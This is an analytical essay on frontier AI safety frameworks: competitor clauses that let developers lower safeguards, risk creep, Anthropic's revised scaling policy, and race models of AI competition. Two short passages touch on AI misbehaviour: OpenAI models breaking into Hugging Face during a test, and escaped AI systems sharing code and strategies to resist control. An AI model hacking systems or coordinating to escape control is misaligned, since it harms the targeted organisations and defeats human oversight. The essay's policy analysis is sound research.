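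Anthropic's clause was originally much narrower. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, in consultation with governments, if AI would help with the defence.

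In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception, which had originally let it loosen restrictions to help stop a dangerous actor. Under the new version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small, so its restraint would make little difference.

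In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also promised to stay more cautious than the other developer. The clause remained in the May 2025 revision of the policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. OpenAI's clause is stricter on one point, because OpenAI has to check that total risk would not rise meaningfully, while Anthropic assumed that its share would be small.

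Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company wrote that whether it followed the framework "may depend on" other developers adopting similar rules, which made the whole framework sound conditional. It removed that line in September 2025. The September version still allowed weaker protection against theft for a model no more capable than "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". According to the Frontier Model Forum, the February version had made the comparison with widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The September version requires only that the other models have weaker security.

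Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison into the threshold itself by treating a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that once two companies have models that could each make the scenario possible, neither model is critical, because removing one would leave the other. Meta would have no safeguards to lower and nothing to announce, since its model would never have crossed the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

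Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, also from February 2025, are vaguer. Microsoft considered how much capability a model added to tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon looked for "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might include competitors' models, but Amazon didn't specify.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

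OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force. When the company published a separate document in May 2026 on how it complies with Californian and European law, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In July, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By August, there was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

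*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the company's response as a rewrite of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was less definite, saying that the company would "evolve" the framework. It described new monitoring, alignment and security measures but did not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified the model under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. No replacement is publicly known, but OpenAI could still drop the clause when it revises the framework.

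No developer is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause, so the lack of an announcement is reasonable evidence that it hasn't used it. OpenAI has recently been adding safeguards. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company was requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

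The lack of announcements is weaker evidence about the less formal comparisons, because outsiders might not hear about it if Meta decided that a model doesn't uniquely enable a disaster, or if OpenAI's advisers gave some weight to a rival's deployment.

### Checking a rival's model from outside

To use a competitor clause honestly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks didn't explain how companies would check any of this.

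Developers struggle to determine what even their own models can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. It explained that capability tests are inherently difficult and take longer as a model approaches a threshold. A company judging a competitor's model usually has less evidence, since it may have to rely on published results that use different methods or exaggerate what the model can do.

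A developer that overestimates its own model's abilities is making a fairly safe mistake, because it will add extra safeguards, as with Claude Opus 4. Under a competitor clause, overestimating a rival's model has the opposite effect, because it gives the developer a reason to remove safeguards. Assuming that a model is dangerous whenever there is doubt is therefore a cautious way to assess the developer's own models, but it is reckless when applied to a rival's because it can lead the developer to drop safeguards without good reason.

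Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and testers can't find them all by questioning the model. If a rival's model answers a dangerous question that the developer's own model refuses, the rival may have another system that detects such conversations and closes the account within minutes. Different techniques can give similar protection. Williams and colleagues also note that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models.

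The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of rivals, because one apparently careless competitor is enough to activate the clause. If a developer watches nine careful rivals and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging each one careless, it has a 37% chance of making at least one such mistake (1 − 0.95^9). This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the outcome depends on the most alarming estimate of a competitor rather than the most optimistic estimate of a system. Commercial pressure makes mistakes more likely, because a company saves money if it judges its rivals careless.

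The final check depends on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, which OpenAI does not quantify. An extra half a percentage point of risk a year is 1 in 200, or 25 times HSE's limit for an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site. Yet it might look negligible if total risk were already 10% a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher than 50 deaths, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

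Vague limits are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median overall score was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. The scores are partly subjective and cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company that hasn't defined an acceptable level of risk would probably struggle to show that a change in risk is small.

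### When matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged

Even if a developer could verify everything about its rival, whether matching its safeguards would be harmless depends on the danger. The argument for matching is strongest for theft. If anyone can already download a model with the same capabilities, thieves gain little by stealing a similar one, so expensive security does little good. Google DeepMind's remaining clause covers roughly this case. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also seems to allow companies to compare security risks with open models, but it is less clear whether it allows the same for safety risks.

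The argument is weaker for misuse, because attackers may not know about the rival's model or be able to switch to it. Suppose 1,000 people would use an unguarded model for cyberattacks, but only 400 know about the rival's model and can run it. If a better-known developer drops its safeguards to the same level, the other 600 get help too. Some of those 600 might have heard of the rival's model but lack the hardware or skill to run it, especially if it is an open model.

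A second unguarded model can also help attackers who already use the first. One model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code, so an attacker with both would be more dangerous than an attacker with only one. This would be true even if both models had the same average score on the developer's tests.

The argument clearly fails for accidents that affect individual users. If a small company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 1 in 100,000 of its 10 million users, it harms 100 people. A larger company with 100 million users and better safeguards might have a rate of 1 in a million, so it also harms 100. If the larger company lets its rate rise to 1 in 110,000, its safeguards are still slightly better than its rival's, but it now harms about 909 people. Total harm rises from 200 people to about 1,009. A company can therefore keep its safeguards better than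 a rival's, as OpenAI promises to do, and still cause a large increase in harm.

Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which arise when AI changes institutions or incentives, might similarly grow with the number of deployments, for example if many employers relied on unreliable hiring systems. One company's use of such a system does not make another's harmless.

For loss of control, the result depends largely on how far the systems share the same flaws, as discussed above. Williams and colleagues also suggest that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which could make them harder to control together than any of them would be alone. Such an exchange is speculative, but a developer that relied on a competitor clause here would have to show that it was unlikely.

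Courts do not always accept the argument that a harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed in turn at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine could truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill even without its contribution. Some courts would nevertheless hold every mine liable for failing to protect its workers. An AI company that adopted safeguards and later removed them might face a further problem, because it would have shown that it knew about the danger.

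### How standards could fall suddenly or gradually

A competitor clause has the greatest effect when several companies have one. Suppose five developers each pose a risk of 1%, and their failures are independent. One of them abandons most of its safeguards, raising its risk to 10%. The other four then relax theirs one after another, each stopping at a risk of 9% so that it remains more protective than the first.

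| Stage | Total risk | Increase at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 1% | 4.9% | |
| One developer rises to 10% | 13.5% | 8.6 points |
| First follower rises to 9% | 20.5% | 7.0 points |
| Second follower rises to 9% | 27.0% | 6.4 points |
| Third follower rises to 9% | 32.9% | 5.9 points |
| Fourth follower rises to 9% | 38.3% | 5.4 points |

The first developer to weaken its safeguards added fewer than nine points. The four that followed together added almost 25, although each kept its safeguards slightly better than its rival's. Each follower added less than the one before it, so the last could most easily argue that its own contribution was small.

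OpenAI's requirement that total risk not rise meaningfully would prevent this cascade if everyone adopted it and applied it properly, since seven points is plainly a meaningful increase. The protection depends entirely on that judgement, however, and each company would be judging its own increase while losing business to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's earlier wording offered less protection because it was based on the assumption that the increase would be small. That assumption would be correct if nearly all the risk came from a shared flaw, because the followers would then add little.

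Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. They contrast it with a slower process in which companies each make small changes and nobody notices how much they add up to. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of the companies concerned, calls the slower process "risk creep" and acknowledges that it can happen when baselines move with the market.

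Under a rule like the one described earlier, which lets each release be 10% riskier than the last, risk can rise almost tenfold over 24 releases (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8). Four companies releasing six models each could reach that point in a year. Each company would have made only six small increases, and every release would have complied with the rule.

If the risk started at 0.1%, it would be close to 1% at the end. Someone who compared only the last two models would see a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a perfectly accurate test against the previous release can't detect the cumulative change.

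The example assumes that each company takes as much risk as the rule allows, which real companies may not do. Some releases will be safer than the models they replace, because developers also improve their safeguards. But a later, riskier model can cancel those gains, and a rule based on the most dangerous model available never requires developers to bring the risk back down.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

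US regulators have used safety standards based on earlier products for medical devices for decades. Under a process called 510(k), a manufacturer can bring many kinds of device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Most applications include no new clinical trial, and the earlier device may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older one.

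*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain from a hip implant made by DePuy through 95 earlier devices, going back more than five decades. The regulator accepted the new design as sufficiently similar to older ones, although the combination of parts had no clinical record. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 after records from British patients showed that about one in eight had needed another operation within five years.

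*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) examined 510(k) devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021, and found that 44% had been cleared by comparison with a device that had also had such a recall. In a further comparison, devices cleared by comparison with a recalled device were about six times as likely as matched devices to have a serious recall.

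The record shows that a faulty product can serve as the reference for new ones, even when a regulator reviews every comparison. It doesn't prove that the comparisons caused the later failures, because some types of device are inherently more dangerous, and those types will tend to have both recalled predecessors and recalls of their own. Most 510(k) devices never have a serious recall, and the process lets manufacturers make small improvements without repeating years of trials.

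AI developers have less protection against this than device makers. No agency checks their claim that a rival's model is comparable, and a model can change far more between releases than a hip implant does. They also have no equivalent of the recall records that Kadakia and colleagues used to measure the problem. But a competitor clause is an exception that a company may never use, whereas much of the medical-device industry routinely brings products to market by comparing them with earlier devices.

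### Fixed baselines and the case for flexibility

An obvious remedy for creep is to compare every model with the same historical baseline. If no release could be more than 10% riskier than the best models of 2023, the twenty-fourth release would face the same limit as the first. A fixed standard also helps outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had become weaker or less specific without a clear explanation.

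Fixed baselines get harder to use as they age. To test what novices could do with the tools of 2021, a developer can switch off their access to AI, but it can't remove what they have already learned from AI. Conditions outside AI also change. Better screening of DNA orders might make a biological attack harder than it was in 2021, while cheaper laboratory equipment might make it easier. The developer would occasionally have to adjust the baseline, and each adjustment would be a chance to loosen the limit.

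The Frontier Model Forum also raises a commercial objection. A developer that kept to a fixed standard while others used weaker safeguards could fall behind, and the Forum doubts that companies could keep to one without industry-wide or international standards. Safeguards can take up considerable computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of its models) that it monitors. At that rate, a company that monitored all its inference could run about a sixth less of it than a rival with the same computing power and no monitoring.

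Developers can also point to biological research, where people sometimes reason similarly. If many laboratories already handle a virus, one more may add little risk, while the first laboratory to create a new pathogen adds a great deal. Williams and colleagues mention this example but note that these laboratories are strictly regulated. Outsiders decide which laboratories may handle a virus and what precautions they must take, so the example doesn't imply that each laboratory may copy the least careful one.

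A better argument for competitor clauses is that they can make companies more honest. Safety frameworks are largely voluntary, and a developer under enough pressure could rewrite its rules. A clause like OpenAI's at least commits the company in advance to announce the change, defend it with evidence and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public may be better off with such a clause than with a strict promise that the company will quietly abandon.

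This argument is stronger now that some frameworks have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company that expects to need an exception might respond by writing vaguer promises. A precise exception would be easier to enforce than a vague promise, but it would also give the company a legal way to lower its safeguards.

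Safety can bring commercial benefits that partly offset its cost. Williams and colleagues suggest that a careful company may win customers and recruit staff more easily, and will be better prepared when regulation arrives. These benefits depend on customers being able to tell which companies are careful, which is hard for them for the same reasons it is hard for rivals.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests, as one approach, that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current level and share enough information for others to check that they comply. This would reveal when a company's standards fell below the rest. It wouldn't stop the industry's level from falling if several companies lowered their standards together, so it would also need a fixed minimum.

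A developer could use a fixed baseline to set the limit and a current one to report how much its model adds to what is already available. That figure is useful to governments and anyone planning defences, and publishing it does little harm if it can't be used to raise the limit. An exception for theft would also be fairly easy to justify where an equally capable model is free to download, since outsiders could test that model themselves.

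A competitor's weaker safeguards are a poor reason for a developer to lower its own safeguards against accidents and loss of control. A developer that keeps its safeguards may still lose customers, money and researchers to the competitor. Whether the public should care about that loss depends on what the developer would have done with those resources.

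## The case for a careful developer to keep building

Anthropic thinks the public should care a great deal if a careful developer falls behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped an earlier promise to pause, arguing that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe. The latest of four revisions since then, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), keeps this argument. Anthropic reasons that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research or benefit the public.

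The argument needs four premises:

1. If the careful developer halts, its rivals will carry on.
2. The rivals' safeguards are weaker.
3. By halting, the careful developer loses safety research and influence that would have made everyone safer.
4. Its presence does not make its rivals so much faster or less careful that these benefits disappear.

Anthropic's text includes the first three premises but not the fourth, which the conclusion also needs. If a careful developer's presence makes other companies move faster, then stopping could lower total risk, even though the remaining companies are less careful.

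Anthropic presents the argument as a forecast, writing that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. That sentence remained in the July revision.

### From a promise to pause to a plan for one company

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Its central promise, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the required safety procedures. Anthropic's own risk had to be acceptable whatever anyone else did, though the company kept the exceptions for reckless competitors described earlier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the Centre for the Governance of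 AI (GovAI), points out that the later exception made every commitment conditional in principle.

Version 3 lists two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promises to advocate the industry-wide safeguards but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it commits to stricter behaviour if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

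For some dangers, what Anthropic commits to do itself nearly matches what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and security against theft. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

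The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises to do itself is widest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security close to Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For its own part, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, central logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports with outside review. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

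According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and raises its safeguards if others do, or if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it calls ambitious but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In the Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

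If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, its Risk Report must also cover how rivals' models and safeguards compare, how much the comparison influenced the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

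These requirements are useful, but none of them covers how Anthropic's own releases affect its rivals' speed or safeguards, so the company could complete the whole analysis without examining the fourth premise. Anthropic defines the comparison in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which assumes that its own conduct has no effect on those risks.

Anthropic can still pause if it chooses. Since April 2026, it has stated in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond those in the appendix.

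### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3, says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies. He helped design them in 2023 and wanted them to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators practices companies had already tried. He thinks this worked for misuse. Anthropic's promise to make its models resist certain dangerous requests forced many departments to cooperate on a difficult but achievable goal.

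At the next level, however, the old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its models from state-backed hackers once they had certain abilities, which its leaders thought could happen within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. Williams and Freund report that he also says RAND's highest security level is not currently achievable.

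He also argues that the old rules distorted the company's judgement. The people deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't, because finding that it had would halt the business. Under version 3, they can report a high risk without triggering a halt.

Karnofsky also doubts that a developer would know when to stop. For example, Anthropic added ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, he thought the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk of helping novices make weapons was high. He thinks a company that paused on such unclear evidence would look alarmist, and that some rivals close behind would see the pause as an opportunity. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone could define them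 well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

Karnofsky makes a good case that the old commitment had serious downsides and was hard to apply, but that doesn't show that total risk is lower if Anthropic keeps building. The distortion he describes could also be a reason to keep the penalty and let somebody outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Objections to the new policy

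Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic will probably attract less attention if it reports a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. According to Mowshowitz, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, raised a related concern that without fixed thresholds there may be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

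Karnofsky answers that the tripwire was never as clear as people imagined, as the ASL-3 case shows. Williams and Freund answer their own worry differently. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Painter himself welcomed the emphasis on transparent reporting. Regular reports could reveal a slow rise in danger, but Anthropic has no obligation to stop if they do, except in the cases listed in the appendix.

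Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people relied on the old commitments when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that breaking them makes future agreements between developers harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, largely conceded this point. He wrote that he and many other employees had shown poor judgement by presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He still thinks version 3 is better, because precise thresholds written years ahead led the company to work on the wrong things. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to break the old rule. But Thomas's defence of the new policy gives rivals little reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise.

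Another objection, raised by Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold, when no comparable danger yet exists. The 2024 exception applied only when a rival was at or near a threshold. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by the spring of 2026. The appendix covers a developer with a clear lead, but it's unclear whether a lead of a few months would count.

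Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for a collective solution, and that Anthropic does less of this than its own reasoning implies it should. Karnofsky replies that there is little political will to slow AI down, and that a company can lose credibility by asking for too much. His critics answer that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public. A developer that says nobody will support a slowdown makes support for one less likely, particularly if politicians regard it as the company most worried about the danger.

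### Whether rivals would carry on, and what a halt would cost

Executives at the leading companies believe the first premise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. These executives know the industry well, but they have an obvious interest in this conclusion.

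There are many potential rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could replace a leading company today. Still, it would be surprising if all of Anthropic's main competitors stopped because Anthropic did. But they might slow down, and the case for continuing to build should account for that.

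The second premise is harder to check, because outsiders can't see most of a rival's safeguards. It also assumes that a careful developer will stay careful. A developer that has to match a hurried rival's release dates has less time for its own tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that those willing to abandon safety may finish first. If so, a careful developer might lose unless it relaxes its standards.

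The third premise is partly persuasive. Safety researchers benefit from access to the newest models, and a company without competitive products would struggle to pay for them. But a company that stopped training more capable models could still study and sell the ones it had, at least for a while. It would lose only the research that depends on newer models or on the revenue from them. That research also helps the public only to the extent that it makes AI safer, whether the company's own or its rivals'.

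### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The fourth premise depends on how competitors affect one another, which economists and philosophers study with race models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

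Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would already have won with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. No team gains by changing its safety when the two are equal, which gives

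s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
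|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Knowing more about capabilities never makes these races safer than knowing nothing, even though openness normally helps build trust.

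The race effect is clearest in the version where everyone's capability is known. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose e = 1 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The leader's safety level is only 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90%. If the second team drops out, the leader's lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%, so the second team's presence added 40 percentage points of risk even though it would not have won.

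This counts against the fourth premise, but the model doesn't include an especially careful team. The leader cuts its precautions because the runner-up would cut its own to overtake. A runner-up that everyone trusted never to do so would put much less pressure on the leader. A careful developer might therefore take part safely if its rivals believed it would stay careful, but convincing them is harder for a company that has just withdrawn its main promise.

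In the model, teams also take fewer risks when enmity is lower, meaning that they mind less about losing. A developer that says it must stay ahead because its competitors are dangerous is describing high enmity, and saying so may increase it.

### What later work adds

The teams in this race harm themselves by cutting precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and all capabilities known, each team's expected payoff is 1/6, but it would be 1/2 if both chose complete safety. Neither team can raise its payoff to 1/2 by itself, because if it takes full precautions, the other can win by taking slightly fewer.

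*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies speed instead of precautions. In Gan's model, AI companies spend a fixed 5% of their computing power on safety research and choose how much to spend on making models more capable. A company that spends more on capability finishes sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the probability of a catastrophe that would ruin every company. With three companies, that probability is 75% over an 18-month race. Gan took this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate of the real risk.

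With two companies the probability is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. In these calculations, the danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the whole rise from 53% to 75% comes from companies racing harder. Each extra competitor gives a company one more rival to take the prize from, and reduces the share of the danger that the company counts as its own.

The figure stops rising at four companies because they are already putting all the computing power they can into capability research. This offers some support for a careful developer continuing to build, since one more competitor can't speed up a race that is already as fast as possible. But if each company adds its own hazard, total risk rises with every company from one to five, even where individual companies race less hard.

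Gan's model also complicates the first premise, because rivals respond when one company holds back. Let Π be the value of the prize and B what each company is worth without it. If one of N evenly matched companies slows down a little, its rivals slow down too when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. In Gan's main case, rivals partly match a larger slowdown by one company, but this achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

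Safety research reduces risk less than it first appears to, because companies respond by racing faster. If each month of research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once the companies sped up. Losing about a quarter of the benefit weakens the third premise but does not overturn it.

Competition also favours speed in other models, but they differ on the effect of information. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in a model of two firms, found that a high enough risk rules out endless racing and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the race is safest when nobody knows anything. This matters for a careful developer that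 publishes detailed reports on its AI systems, since the reports could make its rivals more cautious or hurry them, depending on which model applies.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from people playing a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster than safe development. Participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A careful developer's safe choices might therefore encourage its rivals to make safe choices too, but a lead over them might tempt them to take risks to catch up. The players were not companies with billions of dollars at stake, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

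### Comparing with the wrong alternative

A developer can easily overlook the race effect. Suppose a careful developer's own risk is 10%, and its only rival's is 12% when the rival works without competition. If both take part, they are equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters, but competition makes the rival hurry, which raises its risk to 20%.

If the careful developer takes part, total risk is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%. The rival's risk is 20% only because the careful developer is racing it. If the careful developer stays out, the rival takes its time and total risk is 12%. Taking part therefore adds three percentage points, although the careful developer is safer than its rival in every case. The careful developer would be wrong to defend its decision by saying that the alternative is to leave development to a rival with a risk of 20%.

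Taking part helps only if rivalry leaves the rival's risk below 14%, because half of 10% plus half of 14% is 12%. The general condition is easy to derive. Let a be the careful developer's risk, b the rival's risk without competition, and q the careful developer's chance of finishing first. Taking part lowers total risk only if the race effect, the increase in the rival's risk, is less than

q(b − a)/(1 − q).

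If the two developers are equally likely to finish first, the careful one could allow a race effect of up to the difference between their risks, which is two points here. With an 80% chance of finishing first, it could allow up to eight points, and with a 25% chance, two-thirds of a point. If the rival had a 40% risk even without competition, a careful developer with an even chance of finishing first could allow 30 points. The argument for taking part is therefore strongest for a developer that is likely to win against a much more dangerous rival.

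These figures assume that the careful developer doesn't hurry too. If the race raises its own risk from 10% to 11%, the rival's must stay below 13%. Safety research can offset the added risk from racing. If taking part produces discoveries that cut both developers' risks by a fifth, to 8% and 16%, total risk returns to 12%. To justify taking part, the careful developer then needs to expect a reduction of more than a fifth in both its own systems' risk and its rival's.

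Other companies can also reverse the answer. Suppose they already hurry one another, so that the winner's risk would be 19% without the careful developer. If the careful developer's entry raises their risk to 20%, but its own risk is 10% and it has an even chance of finishing first, total risk falls from 19% to 15%. In this case it is almost right to compare the careful developer with hurried rivals, because they would hurry without it. Supporters of Anthropic's position can reasonably say that this is closer to the present industry than a race between two companies is. They would still have to show that Anthropic causes only a small part of the hurry.

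### Evidence on the race effect and on rivals' standards

Nobody has measured the race effect of any AI developer. Measuring it would require knowing how fast and how carefully the developer's rivals would have worked without it, and there is no comparable industry without that developer to observe. The race models show that the effect could be large, but their results depend on assumed prizes, risks and motives.

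Anthropic's history makes it hard to believe that the company has had no effect on how fast its competitors move. Mowshowitz writes that many people had understood, partly from employees, that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. By early 2026, he says, its Claude Opus 4.6 model and its programming tool Claude Code were clearly at the frontier. A developer at the frontier presumably puts more pressure on its competitors than one that follows behind, though it is unknown how much of their speed is due to Anthropic.

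The evidence that Anthropic has raised standards is more concrete. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some companies might have written such frameworks anyway, but Anthropic's example probably had some influence.

Other companies may also copy its exceptions. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own, though that doesn't prove one caused the other. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's acceptance of the race to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Both are predictions, and neither analysis documents a company that has lowered its safeguards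 because of the change.

Most of this evidence concerns what companies have written, and a published framework may do little to lower a model's risk. In the two-company example, the decision depends on whether competition raises the rival's risk by more than two percentage points. Developers cannot yet estimate their own risk that precisely, let alone a change in a rival's.

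## "Someone else will build it anyway" as a reason and as an excuse

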